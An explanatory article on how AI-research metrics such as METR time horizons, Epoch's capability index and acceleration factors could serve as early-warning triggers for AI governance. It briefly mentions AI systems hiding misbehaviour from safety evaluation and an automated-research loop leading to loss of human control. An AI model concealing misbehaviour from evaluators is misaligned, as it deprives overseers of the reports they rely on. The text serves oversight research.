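# AI research metrics as early-warning indicators for governance

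## What an early-warning indicator is and what a trigger requires

An early-warning indicator is a measurement that people read as a sign of something they cannot yet observe directly. In AI governance, this is usually a dangerous capability that AI systems may soon have. The measurements come from AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from outside evaluators. They include test scores, counts of experiments, computing use, staff surveys and the share of code that AI writes. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have tried to turn such measurements into warnings and to decide in advance what action a warning requires. Much of the recent effort concerns AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do parts of AI development, from writing code to choosing research ideas.

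### From measurement to action

A river town's flood warning system shows how a measurement, an indicator, a threshold and a trigger differ. A gauge upstream measures the height of the water. That measurement becomes an indicator once someone reads it as a sign that the town will flood. The council has marked a threshold on the gauge at four metres, and its rule is that the duty officer closes the flood gates when the water passes the mark. The rule is a trigger because it ties the crossing of a threshold to a stated action by a named party.

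Suppose water takes six hours to travel from the gauge to the town. Those six hours are the lead time. If the gates take eight hours to close, the warning comes too late, however accurate the gauge is. The gauge is a leading indicator because it moves before the flood. Wet cellars are a lagging indicator. They are rarely wrong, but they appear too late for the officer to act. If the river spills into a meadow before it reaches the town, the officer closes the gates unnecessarily, which is a false alarm. A cloudburst below the gauge can also flood the town without warning, which is a missed alarm. Lowering the mark at which the officer closes the gates gives more lead time but causes more false alarms. It doesn't prevent the missed alarm, because the gauge can't detect rain that falls below it. Many warning systems also have a lower mark, called an alert threshold, at which the officer drives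 out to the gates but doesn't close them yet.

A town can use records of past floods to set its flood-warning levels, but AI developers have no comparable record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts for checking methods among the field's main weaknesses. People therefore choose AI thresholds largely by arguing about what would be dangerous.

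Indicators usually measure a model's capability, which is only part of risk, because harm also depends on who can use the model and on the defences around it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as an imperfect but useful proxy for regulation, because evaluators can assess it more easily than risk. An alert threshold is meant to be crossed while risk is still low. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

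*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) pairs each threshold for a risk indicator with a threshold for a control indicator. Simpler accounts omit this second threshold, which is a measurable target for how well the safeguards must work to keep the risk tolerable. Without such a target, a trigger that requires only "better security" lets the responsible party decide how much better.

### The stages of AI research and their measurements

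*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can be used at each stage, and its use leaves different traces at each.

Evaluators can test how well a model chooses research ideas by asking it which of two ideas will work better and comparing its answers with experts' answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a variant of this test. The company took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour, and showed its models the work up to that point. Another model, which knew how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments where the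 human choice left room for improvement, so the figures measure change between models and do not show that AI has better research judgement than people.

Designing an experiment mostly means writing and debugging code and preparing data. There are many coding tests, and a company can also count how much of its code AI models write. In May 2026, Anthropic's models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

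The obvious way to measure experimentation is to count the experiments each researcher runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks this number from January 2025 and shows that it was highest in August 2026. It rose as use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, increased. But OpenAI's computing power, or compute, had also grown a great deal, and more compute would allow more experiments with or without agents.

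Analysis is harder to measure separately. In one related test, CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later, when scores were too high to distinguish between good models. But reproducing a known result is much easier than making sense of a surprising one.

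Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's catalogue of occupations, divides the work more finely, into six phases and more than sixty tasks. It is meant to counter what the research group calls streetlighting, or extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. OpenAI's data on its researchers' use of agents, sorted by Epoch's phases, supports the concern. Code dominated in January 2026, and although every category had grown by August, high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. The tasks measured most are those where AI already does most of the work. OpenAI expects the tasks that resist automation to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks, which would make a count of code less informative even as it rises.

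Indicators also differ in timing. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It classes tests as leading indicators, because a model can do a task before anyone relies on it to do so. It classes data on actual use inside companies as trailing, though closer to real conditions. Whether an indicator leads or trails also depends on the event in question. The share of code that AI writes lags behind the automation of coding, but it may well lead a general speed-up of AI progress, if one comes.

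### Why research automation gets so much attention

Most dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, threaten harm in one field. Automated AI research could bring all the others forward. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes the mechanism as a loop. AI systems enlarge the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better systems, and those systems enlarge it again. If the loop is strong enough, biological and cyber threats and the loss of human control over AI could all arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

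Companies use new models internally before they release them, and Toner and colleagues warn that AI research might also accelerate greatly inside a company with few visible effects until the company's products suddenly had a very large impact. Human understanding of the research would tend to shrink as AI systems produced more work than people could review. Sarma and colleagues therefore call the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability.

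AI research is also convenient to monitor because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Chan, Winter and colleagues give these same features as a reason to expect its early automation. For each new model, Anthropic runs a test in which the model must make a small training program run as fast as possible without breaking it, and the result can be measured by timing the program. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. By contrast, the ideal test for weapons advice would have untrained people try to make and release a weapon with a model's help, while a control group tried without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use question sets and harmless stand-ins.

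The advantage of being easier to measure may be shrinking. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's survey of public models in November 2026, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The advantage holds for well-specified engineering tasks, but much less for judgement about what to research.

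The loop may also turn out to be weak. Each advance may take more effort than the last, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training runs take months. Experiments need compute, which adding researchers, human or artificial, does not supply. Anthropic describes one future in which the trend flattens for reasons like these or because chips and electricity run short, though the company thinks this unlikely. Participants in the Georgetown workshop also disagreed about how far skill at AI research carries over to other fields. If systems that can automate AI research still need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, to become good at biology or manufacturing, governments would have time to act between the automation and its wider effects.

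Faster research may also help defenders. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher can work on safety and on protecting critical infrastructure as well as on capability. Chan, Winter and colleagues allow that attack and defence might keep pace with each other in cyber security, where both are largely digital. They are less hopeful about biology, because a virus spreads by itself while people must manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that safety research may be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide misbehaviour. A single figure for the speed of research would not show which side was gaining. To find out, companies would have to measure the automation of safety work separately, as the same paper recommends.

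The workshop found that new data may not settle in advance whether AI progress will explode or plateau, because people who expect either outcome can fit contrary evidence into their view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could see a limit of intelligence, while optimists could blame a shortage of good software tools. When AI took over more research tasks, optimists could see compounding gains, while sceptics could say that these were the easy tasks and that progress would stall after them. Even a large change in an indicator gives a government little reason to act if both camps can explain it equally well.

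### The if-then commitments of 2023

The practice of fixing a response in advance took shape in AI policy in 2023. That September, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published while the group was still called ARC Evals, proposed that each developer state which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections and under what conditions it would stop. It recommended that a policy cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. A month later, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on the major companies to publish "if-then" commitments, which would specify the safety measures they would take if their systems reached specific red-line capabilities. These commitments would serve until regulation was complete.

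Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, stated it most plainly in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if they are not. Part of the appeal was political, because people who expected the capability within months could sign the same commitment as people who never expected it, for whom it would require little more than some testing. Karnofsky also noted that tests are generally easier than the real task, so failing them is good evidence that a model is safe, but passing them proves little. He therefore suggested a buffer, with the "then" part taking effect when tests show that the capability is near. This began to happen in 2025, when, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced that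 new models had set off early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed.

These commitments fit weapons advice better than they fit research automation, because the safeguards for weapons advice are at least easy to name. The developer has to keep the model from helping and keep thieves from taking it. In 2023, METR mentioned the automation of AI research as an extreme case for which sufficient protection was very far from what anyone could then achieve, and for which a policy might have to commit to an indefinite pause. A company could put that commitment in writing and still not carry it out.

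### Three requirements

An indicator works as a warning that leads to action only if it tracks the danger, it changes early enough for people to respond, and someone is required to act on it.

An indicator can easily fail to track the outcome it is meant to predict. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from across the economy, looked like a natural leading indicator of job automation. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how models matched industry experts on it soon after its release while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch attributes this to the constraints of testing, since a test needs clean, closed tasks to be run quickly and often, and most jobs are messier.

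Early warning is particularly difficult for research automation. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks as a ladder, from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy, and in January 2026 they knew of no tests for the top two rungs. Full automation needs all the rungs, so the most informative data may appear only shortly before it happens. As a partial substitute, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from one rung to the next. Testing earlier and more cautiously risks more false alarms, and METR conceded in 2023 that nobody could promise metrics that would catch the early signs without constantly producing false alarms.

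Proposals are most often vague about the duty to act. Sarma and colleagues rightly ask for concrete triggers based on observable indicators, and offer as an example the point at which AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. In their example, planners respond by revising their assumptions about how much time remains, which is sensible but doesn't oblige any company or agency to change its conduct. Even METR's original design allowed a developer to continue past its own limit in some scenarios, if it judged its competitors' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted the alternatives. The developer had to tell its staff, its board and the state that it was continuing and that this was no longer safe.

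## Tests of AI systems on research tasks

Tests can warn earlier than data from inside companies, but how early, and how precisely, depends on how evaluators build them.

### Building a test

A task consists of written instructions, a computer to work on and a program that scores the result. In METR's main collection, the instructions might be to implement a function or to train a classifier, a small model that sorts inputs into categories. Automatic scoring lets evaluators repeat a test hundreds of times and ensures that the same answer always gets the same score, but it also restricts them to tasks that a program can score.

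A score such as 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the tasks are, so evaluators also have people attempt them and use their results as a human baseline. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cyber security, with about five years' experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and it asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours.

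METR's tasks typically had about four human attempts each, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians at Berkeley. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

The hired professionals start with no knowledge of the project. METR likens them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need for equivalent work in a regular job. An AI company's own researchers already know their projects, so an AI that completes a task METR rates at two hours may save them much less than two hours.

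Before the test, the evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its interaction with them. They adjust the scaffold on a small group of practice tasks, because a poor scaffold can hide what the model can do. METR then runs the model six times on every task, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. These runs, about a thousand in total, should take a day, but broken infrastructure and checks for cheating extend the process to at least one or two weeks. If the company is already using the model, this reduces the lead time by the same amount.

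The most common tests use software engineering tasks. They measure whether a model can write working code, but not whether it can decide what to build or write code that colleagues could work with later. METR found that AI agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using a scoring program.

In machine-learning tasks, the AI system must improve something measurable, such as the speed of a training program or the accuracy of a small model. Examples include RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems, and Anthropic's speed-up test. Scores on these tasks can keep rising after a pass-or-fail test would have reached its maximum, but the AI system does not choose which quantity to improve. The experiments also have to be small, because evaluators cannot repeat a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

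The third kind of test is replication, as in CORE-Bench. In a harder version, the model gets only the paper and has to write the code itself. Evaluators can score the attempt because they already know the right answer, but this also means the tasks don't test how well a model interprets surprising results.

### The time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a common scale for such tests, the 50% time horizon. A model's horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people on tasks from RE-Bench and a broader collection called HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter tasks.

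To find a model's horizon, METR starts from a table with one row per run. Each row holds the human time for the task and whether the model succeeded. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards near-certain failure on long ones. Task length enters as a logarithm, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. In Nguyen and Fithian's notation, the curve for one model is

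$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\,\log_2 t$$

where *p*(*t*) is the probability of success on a task that takes people time *t*. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects the model's general ability on these tasks, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any chosen probability *q*:

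$$h_q = 2^{\left(\alpha - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. At 80% the odds are 4, and the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2 to the power (ln 4)/β.

METR originally estimated, for example, that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% chance of completing tasks that take 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.42 doublings. Over those doublings, the log-odds of success fall from ln 4 (1.386) to zero. The slope β is therefore 1.386 divided by 3.42, or about 0.41, which means each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third.

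With that slope, the curve predicts that the model completes 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 28% of tasks that take a person 24 hours. The model is therefore expected to fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks despite its horizon of nearly five hours, and a policy that treats that horizon as the limit of what the model can do will miss its successes on longer tasks.

The success rate that matters depends on the work. If a failed attempt uses few resources and is easy to spot, a laboratory can run the model several times and keep the attempt that worked, so even a 50% success rate may be enough to speed research up. Long unsupervised work needs far higher reliability, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives about seven seconds,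 which is useful only to show how short those tasks would have to be.

Repeated attempts help less than the curve suggests. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so another attempt would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

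The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, but it is also easy to misread as how long an AI system can work alone. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### The trend and the numbers on it

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the new estimates. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which Cotra wrote at METR in March 2026. METR gets the confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing tasks and runs at random from its data and refitting the curve each time.

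| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 |

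Changing the tasks also changed the apparent speed of progress. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old collection and 131 days on the new one. For models released since 2024, it was 109 and 89 days. The doubling times fell because estimates for older models went down (by 57% for one version of GPT-4) and those for recent models went up (by 55% for GPT-5). METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different spread of difficulty, which is natural when a collection is updated without strict selection rules. It considers the new collection better overall. But if a company's trigger depended on the doubling time, an evaluator could activate or deactivate it by editing the list of tasks.

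Errors in the human times affect the trend much less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%.

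If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be ruled out from the public data. In that case, the hardest tasks would look shorter than they should, and the horizon would have been growing faster than the chart shows.

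METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship, difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, and rose steadily elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the horizon's growth in those years probably overstates the gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

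These results suggest defining a threshold relative to an earlier model, such as "eight times the horizon of last year's model, on the same tasks". Relative horizons have held up under reanalysis, whereas a change of method can double or halve an absolute horizon such as "40 hours".

### When the long tasks run out

Evaluators can locate the 50% point well only if they have both tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026, METR had few tasks left that models usually failed. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting, and two days later Cotra put the figure at about 12 hours.

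Cotra did not take even that number literally. The collection had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. The lengths of these tasks were also uncertain, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more that it had across all subjects.

If a company had promised stronger security once a model's horizon reached 40 hours, a working week, the test could not have shown with confidence whether Opus 4.6 had reached that threshold. The model's interval ran from about 5 hours to well above 40. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It was the last model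 in the series, and METR published no replacement until November.

A test near saturation can still show that a model has passed a low threshold. For example, Opus 4.6 almost certainly had a time horizon of more than four hours. But such a test can't show that a model remains below a high threshold, which is the finding a company needs to continue as before.

Saturation is hard to avoid because test designers tend to write tasks that present models can partly do, while thresholds for dangerous capabilities lie beyond present models. A test also saturates sooner when AI is improving faster, which is when governments and companies most need it. If the longest tasks are eight times the current horizon, models catch up with them in 21 months when the horizon doubles every seven months, and in a year when it doubles every four.

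### METR's harder tasks of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published results on a new set of harder tasks. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (some 110 days), which is between the January estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but the new figure confirms the faster pace of recent years and does not show a further acceleration.

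The results also bear on how much weight to give one measurement from a nearly saturated test. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by then on software tasks like METR's, but doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure it. The November figure is close to the January forecast, but it comes from different tasks and covers only public models, so it doesn't settle which forecast was better.

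Harder tasks restore precision but require much more human time. If four people each attempted one 27-hour task, they would spend more than a hundred hours of skilled work on a single data point, and some of them might fail. *BRIDGE* (2026), which is about predicting human completion times from the performance of AI models, criticises METR's approach for requiring a separate human study for each set of tasks. Prediction would take far less human time, but it would weaken the scale, because METR's hours are useful only if they are measured on people, independently of the models being tested.

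Above some length, increases in a model's time horizon may be a poor guide to what it can newly do. Cotra points out that most long tasks are bundles of shorter ones. Five people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a team can divide a month-long software project, and should divide one of several years. If an AI system can reliably do 80 hours of connected work, a group of such systems might handle projects of almost any size by dividing them up, with some systems managing the others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, but expects it to go surprisingly far for many kinds of software. A colleague of Cotra's proposed instead measuring the calendar time that a large team would need.

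### Comparing models with people

Another way round the shortage of long tasks is to give people and models the same problem and compare the quality of their work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. This method therefore also has a ceiling, because once models reach that level, the comparison can still show that the next model is better than people, but the human results no longer help measure how much better.

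METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of a method without that ceiling. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script, which further trains an existing model, run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

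Evaluators could repeat this comparison with every new model, using the previous one as the baseline. The result measures the gain from a better model rather than from having AI at all, and the pilot covers only one well-defined engineering task. Each run also takes a skilled person's working day.

### Tasks that need judgement

In November, METR also included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

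Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this is fairly direct evidence that AI research could not yet be fully automated, but weak evidence about how long that will remain true. A verdict of "none useful" has the opposite problem to saturation, because models can improve a great deal below the bar without changing the count. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. To serve as an early warning, such a test needs to give partial credit, so that a design that nearly works scores higher than a hopeless one.

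One plausible reason judgement lags is that it is harder to train. Developers have achieved much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This is easiest when a computer can check success, and much harder when success is vague or takes months to appear, as with the choice of a research direction. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) had already noted that all of METR's original tasks could be scored automatically, and so belonged to the area where this training works best. The time horizon therefore measures models where they are strongest and will tend to exaggerate their ability at research as a whole.

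Tests on real work have had similar results. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two models at the top of its index of general capability. Human graders can assess work like this in full, but they are slow and may disagree with one another. Their standards can also drift from one model to the next, which would make results less comparable over time and so less useful for early warning.

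Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from a capability index rather than from METR's measured results, so part of the difference may come from the conversion.

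A constant gap would do little harm, because a company could allow for it when setting a threshold. But Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, AI systems will cross a threshold set in hours of clean, checkable work longer and longer before they have the ability it is meant to indicate. The company would have more time to prepare, but also a better argument each time for treating the warning as a false alarm.

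## Combined capability scores and the speed of progress

A rule that applies when AI progress speeds up requires a way to measure that speed. No single test can provide this, because how fast scores rise depends on the test as well as on the models.

### Why one test is not enough

A test can distinguish models only when their scores are between near zero and saturation. How fast scores rise in that range depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If all the questions are about equally hard, a model that can answer a few of them is close to answering most of them, so scores rise quickly as models improve. The same improvement raises scores more slowly when the questions range from easy to very hard.

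Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests on which the same model would score about 50%. To go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, a model must gain about 35 points of general capability on Epoch's scale. The same rise on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, takes only about 13 points. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year. At that constant pace, the rise would take two and a half years on WeirdML but eleven months on ARC-AGI, so someone watching only ARC-AGI could easily mistake steady progress for a sudden acceleration.

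Counting how many tests models saturate in a row doesn't help measure the speed of progress unless one knows how much harder each test was than the one before.

### How a capability index joins tests

A capability index is a single score for a model's general ability, fitted from its results on many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It adapts a technique from education that makes students comparable even if they sat different exams. The expected score of model *m* on test *b* is

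$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. METR's time-horizon curve has the same S-shape, but METR measures difficulty in human working time. Here the difficulty comes from the models' own results, so nobody has to time any people.

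The method can compare models that have no useful test in common, as long as other models link them. Suppose three tests, old, middle and new, all have a slope of 0.1. One model scores 88% on the old test and 50% on the middle one, so by the formula the old test is 20 points easier than the middle one. A later model scores 73% on the middle test and 27% on the new one, so it is 10 points above the middle test and 10 points below the new one. The new test is therefore 40 points harder than the old one, although no model took both. However, an error in the middle link of such a chain shifts everything beyond it.

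A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by making the gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs, and left out models with results on three tests or fewer. The fit does not use release dates, so any straight line or bend that appears when the estimated capabilities are plotted against time does not come from the method.

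The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so someone has to choose them. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues gave one old test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch AI notes that the index has no maximum. Because the zero is arbitrary, calling a model with 165 points "10% better" than GPT-5 is meaningless. The ratio of two growth rates is meaningful, because changing the unit multiplies both rates equally.

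Published scores also change as new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in Epoch's December 2025 data, but GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead in the September 2026 data. Two points is nearly two months of progress at the recent rate. Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates the difficulty of new tests on which few models have done well, so the newest part of the trend is probably the least stable. In November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, which gives each model a range of plausible scores. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) presents better-justified uncertainty as the main benefit.

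### From scores to an acceleration factor

The acceleration factor is the present rate of progress divided by the rate in a baseline period. To estimate it from an index, an analyst usually keeps only the models that set a record on release, chooses a break date, fits one line to the scores before that date and another to the scores after it, and divides the second slope by the first.

Suppose a record model appears every three months, and the eight models score 100, 102, 105, 106, 108, 112, 115 and 122. If the break falls after the fourth model, the slopes before and after it are 8.4 and 18 points a year, so progress has sped up by a factor of 2.1. The table shows how small changes affect that factor.

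| Change | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 18 | 2.1 |
| Break one model earlier | 10 | 15.6 | 1.6 |
| Break one model later | 8 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Last model left out | 8.4 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Last model scores 118, not 122 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| A rival's model with 103 points added at the start | 4 | 18 | 4.5 |

The last row has the largest effect and is the easiest to overlook. The rival's early model takes the record from the model that scored 102, which flattens the first line, and dividing by that line's smaller slope gives a larger ratio. An argument about whether AI is accelerating now can therefore depend on how good one model was years ago.

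The eight scores could also reflect a one-time jump. A single line rising 9.7 points a year through the first seven models, followed by a jump of about five points at the eighth, fits slightly better than the two lines do. This is partly because a jump at the last model can always be sized to match that model's score exactly. Only scores from later models can show which explanation is right. The two predictions differ by one point for a model released three months after the eighth, far less than the uncertainty in a typical score, and by seven points for a model released a year after it.

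Automatic methods choose the break date from the data, but they don't remove the problem. Ho and colleagues tested one on simulated data in which the speed of progress doubled. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long, whereas the size of the acceleration had little effect on detection time. When they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend it for flagging cases that deserve investigation, so it could serve as an alert threshold, but it produces too many false alarms to trigger a pause by itself.

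### What the ratio means

The index treats a rise from 130 to 140 as equal to a rise from 150 to 160 only because its formula gives them the same effect on test scores. They may not be equal gains in the ability to do research. If each point above 140 represented half as much research ability as a point below it, a measured doubling of speed at 140 would not be an acceleration.

Ho and colleagues compared the index with METR's time horizons and found a fairly close fit. A year's progress at the rate they measured, 0.55 units on the index, corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long. Linear growth on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can do. Neither scale is the true measure of progress, but for a government worried about how much work AI could take over, steady progress on the index may already mean that this amount is growing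 at an accelerating rate.

A combined score also hides differences between models. Anthropic's models did better than the index predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images, while Google's did the reverse. If the lead passes from one developer to another, part of the change in slope may reflect which skills the tests favour.

Training towards benchmarks could distort the slope too, but only if its effect grows over time. If it added five points to every model's score, the slope would stay the same. Ho and colleagues looked for the effect by comparing tests whose results leading developers had published with other tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress, and chance could easily have produced a gap of that size. This is mildly reassuring about the level of the scores, but it doesn't show whether the gap is growing.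 The comparison also can't detect training that improves models on tasks with checkable answers in general, because most tests in both groups consist of such tasks.

Even a perfect acceleration factor would provide different information from a capability score. A score is evidence of what a model can do now, while the rate of progress helps estimate how soon later models will reach a given level, and so how much time is left. If a dangerous level is 28 points away, models will reach it in two years at 14 points a year, or in one year at twice that rate. The rate doesn't show whether present models are dangerous. It can also fall again, whereas a capability that models have reached rarely disappears.

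A rule based on a rate of progress needs a fixed baseline. If a company always compared the past year with the two years before it, a lasting acceleration would gradually become part of the baseline, and the ratio of the two rates would drift back to 1 even though progress had not slowed.

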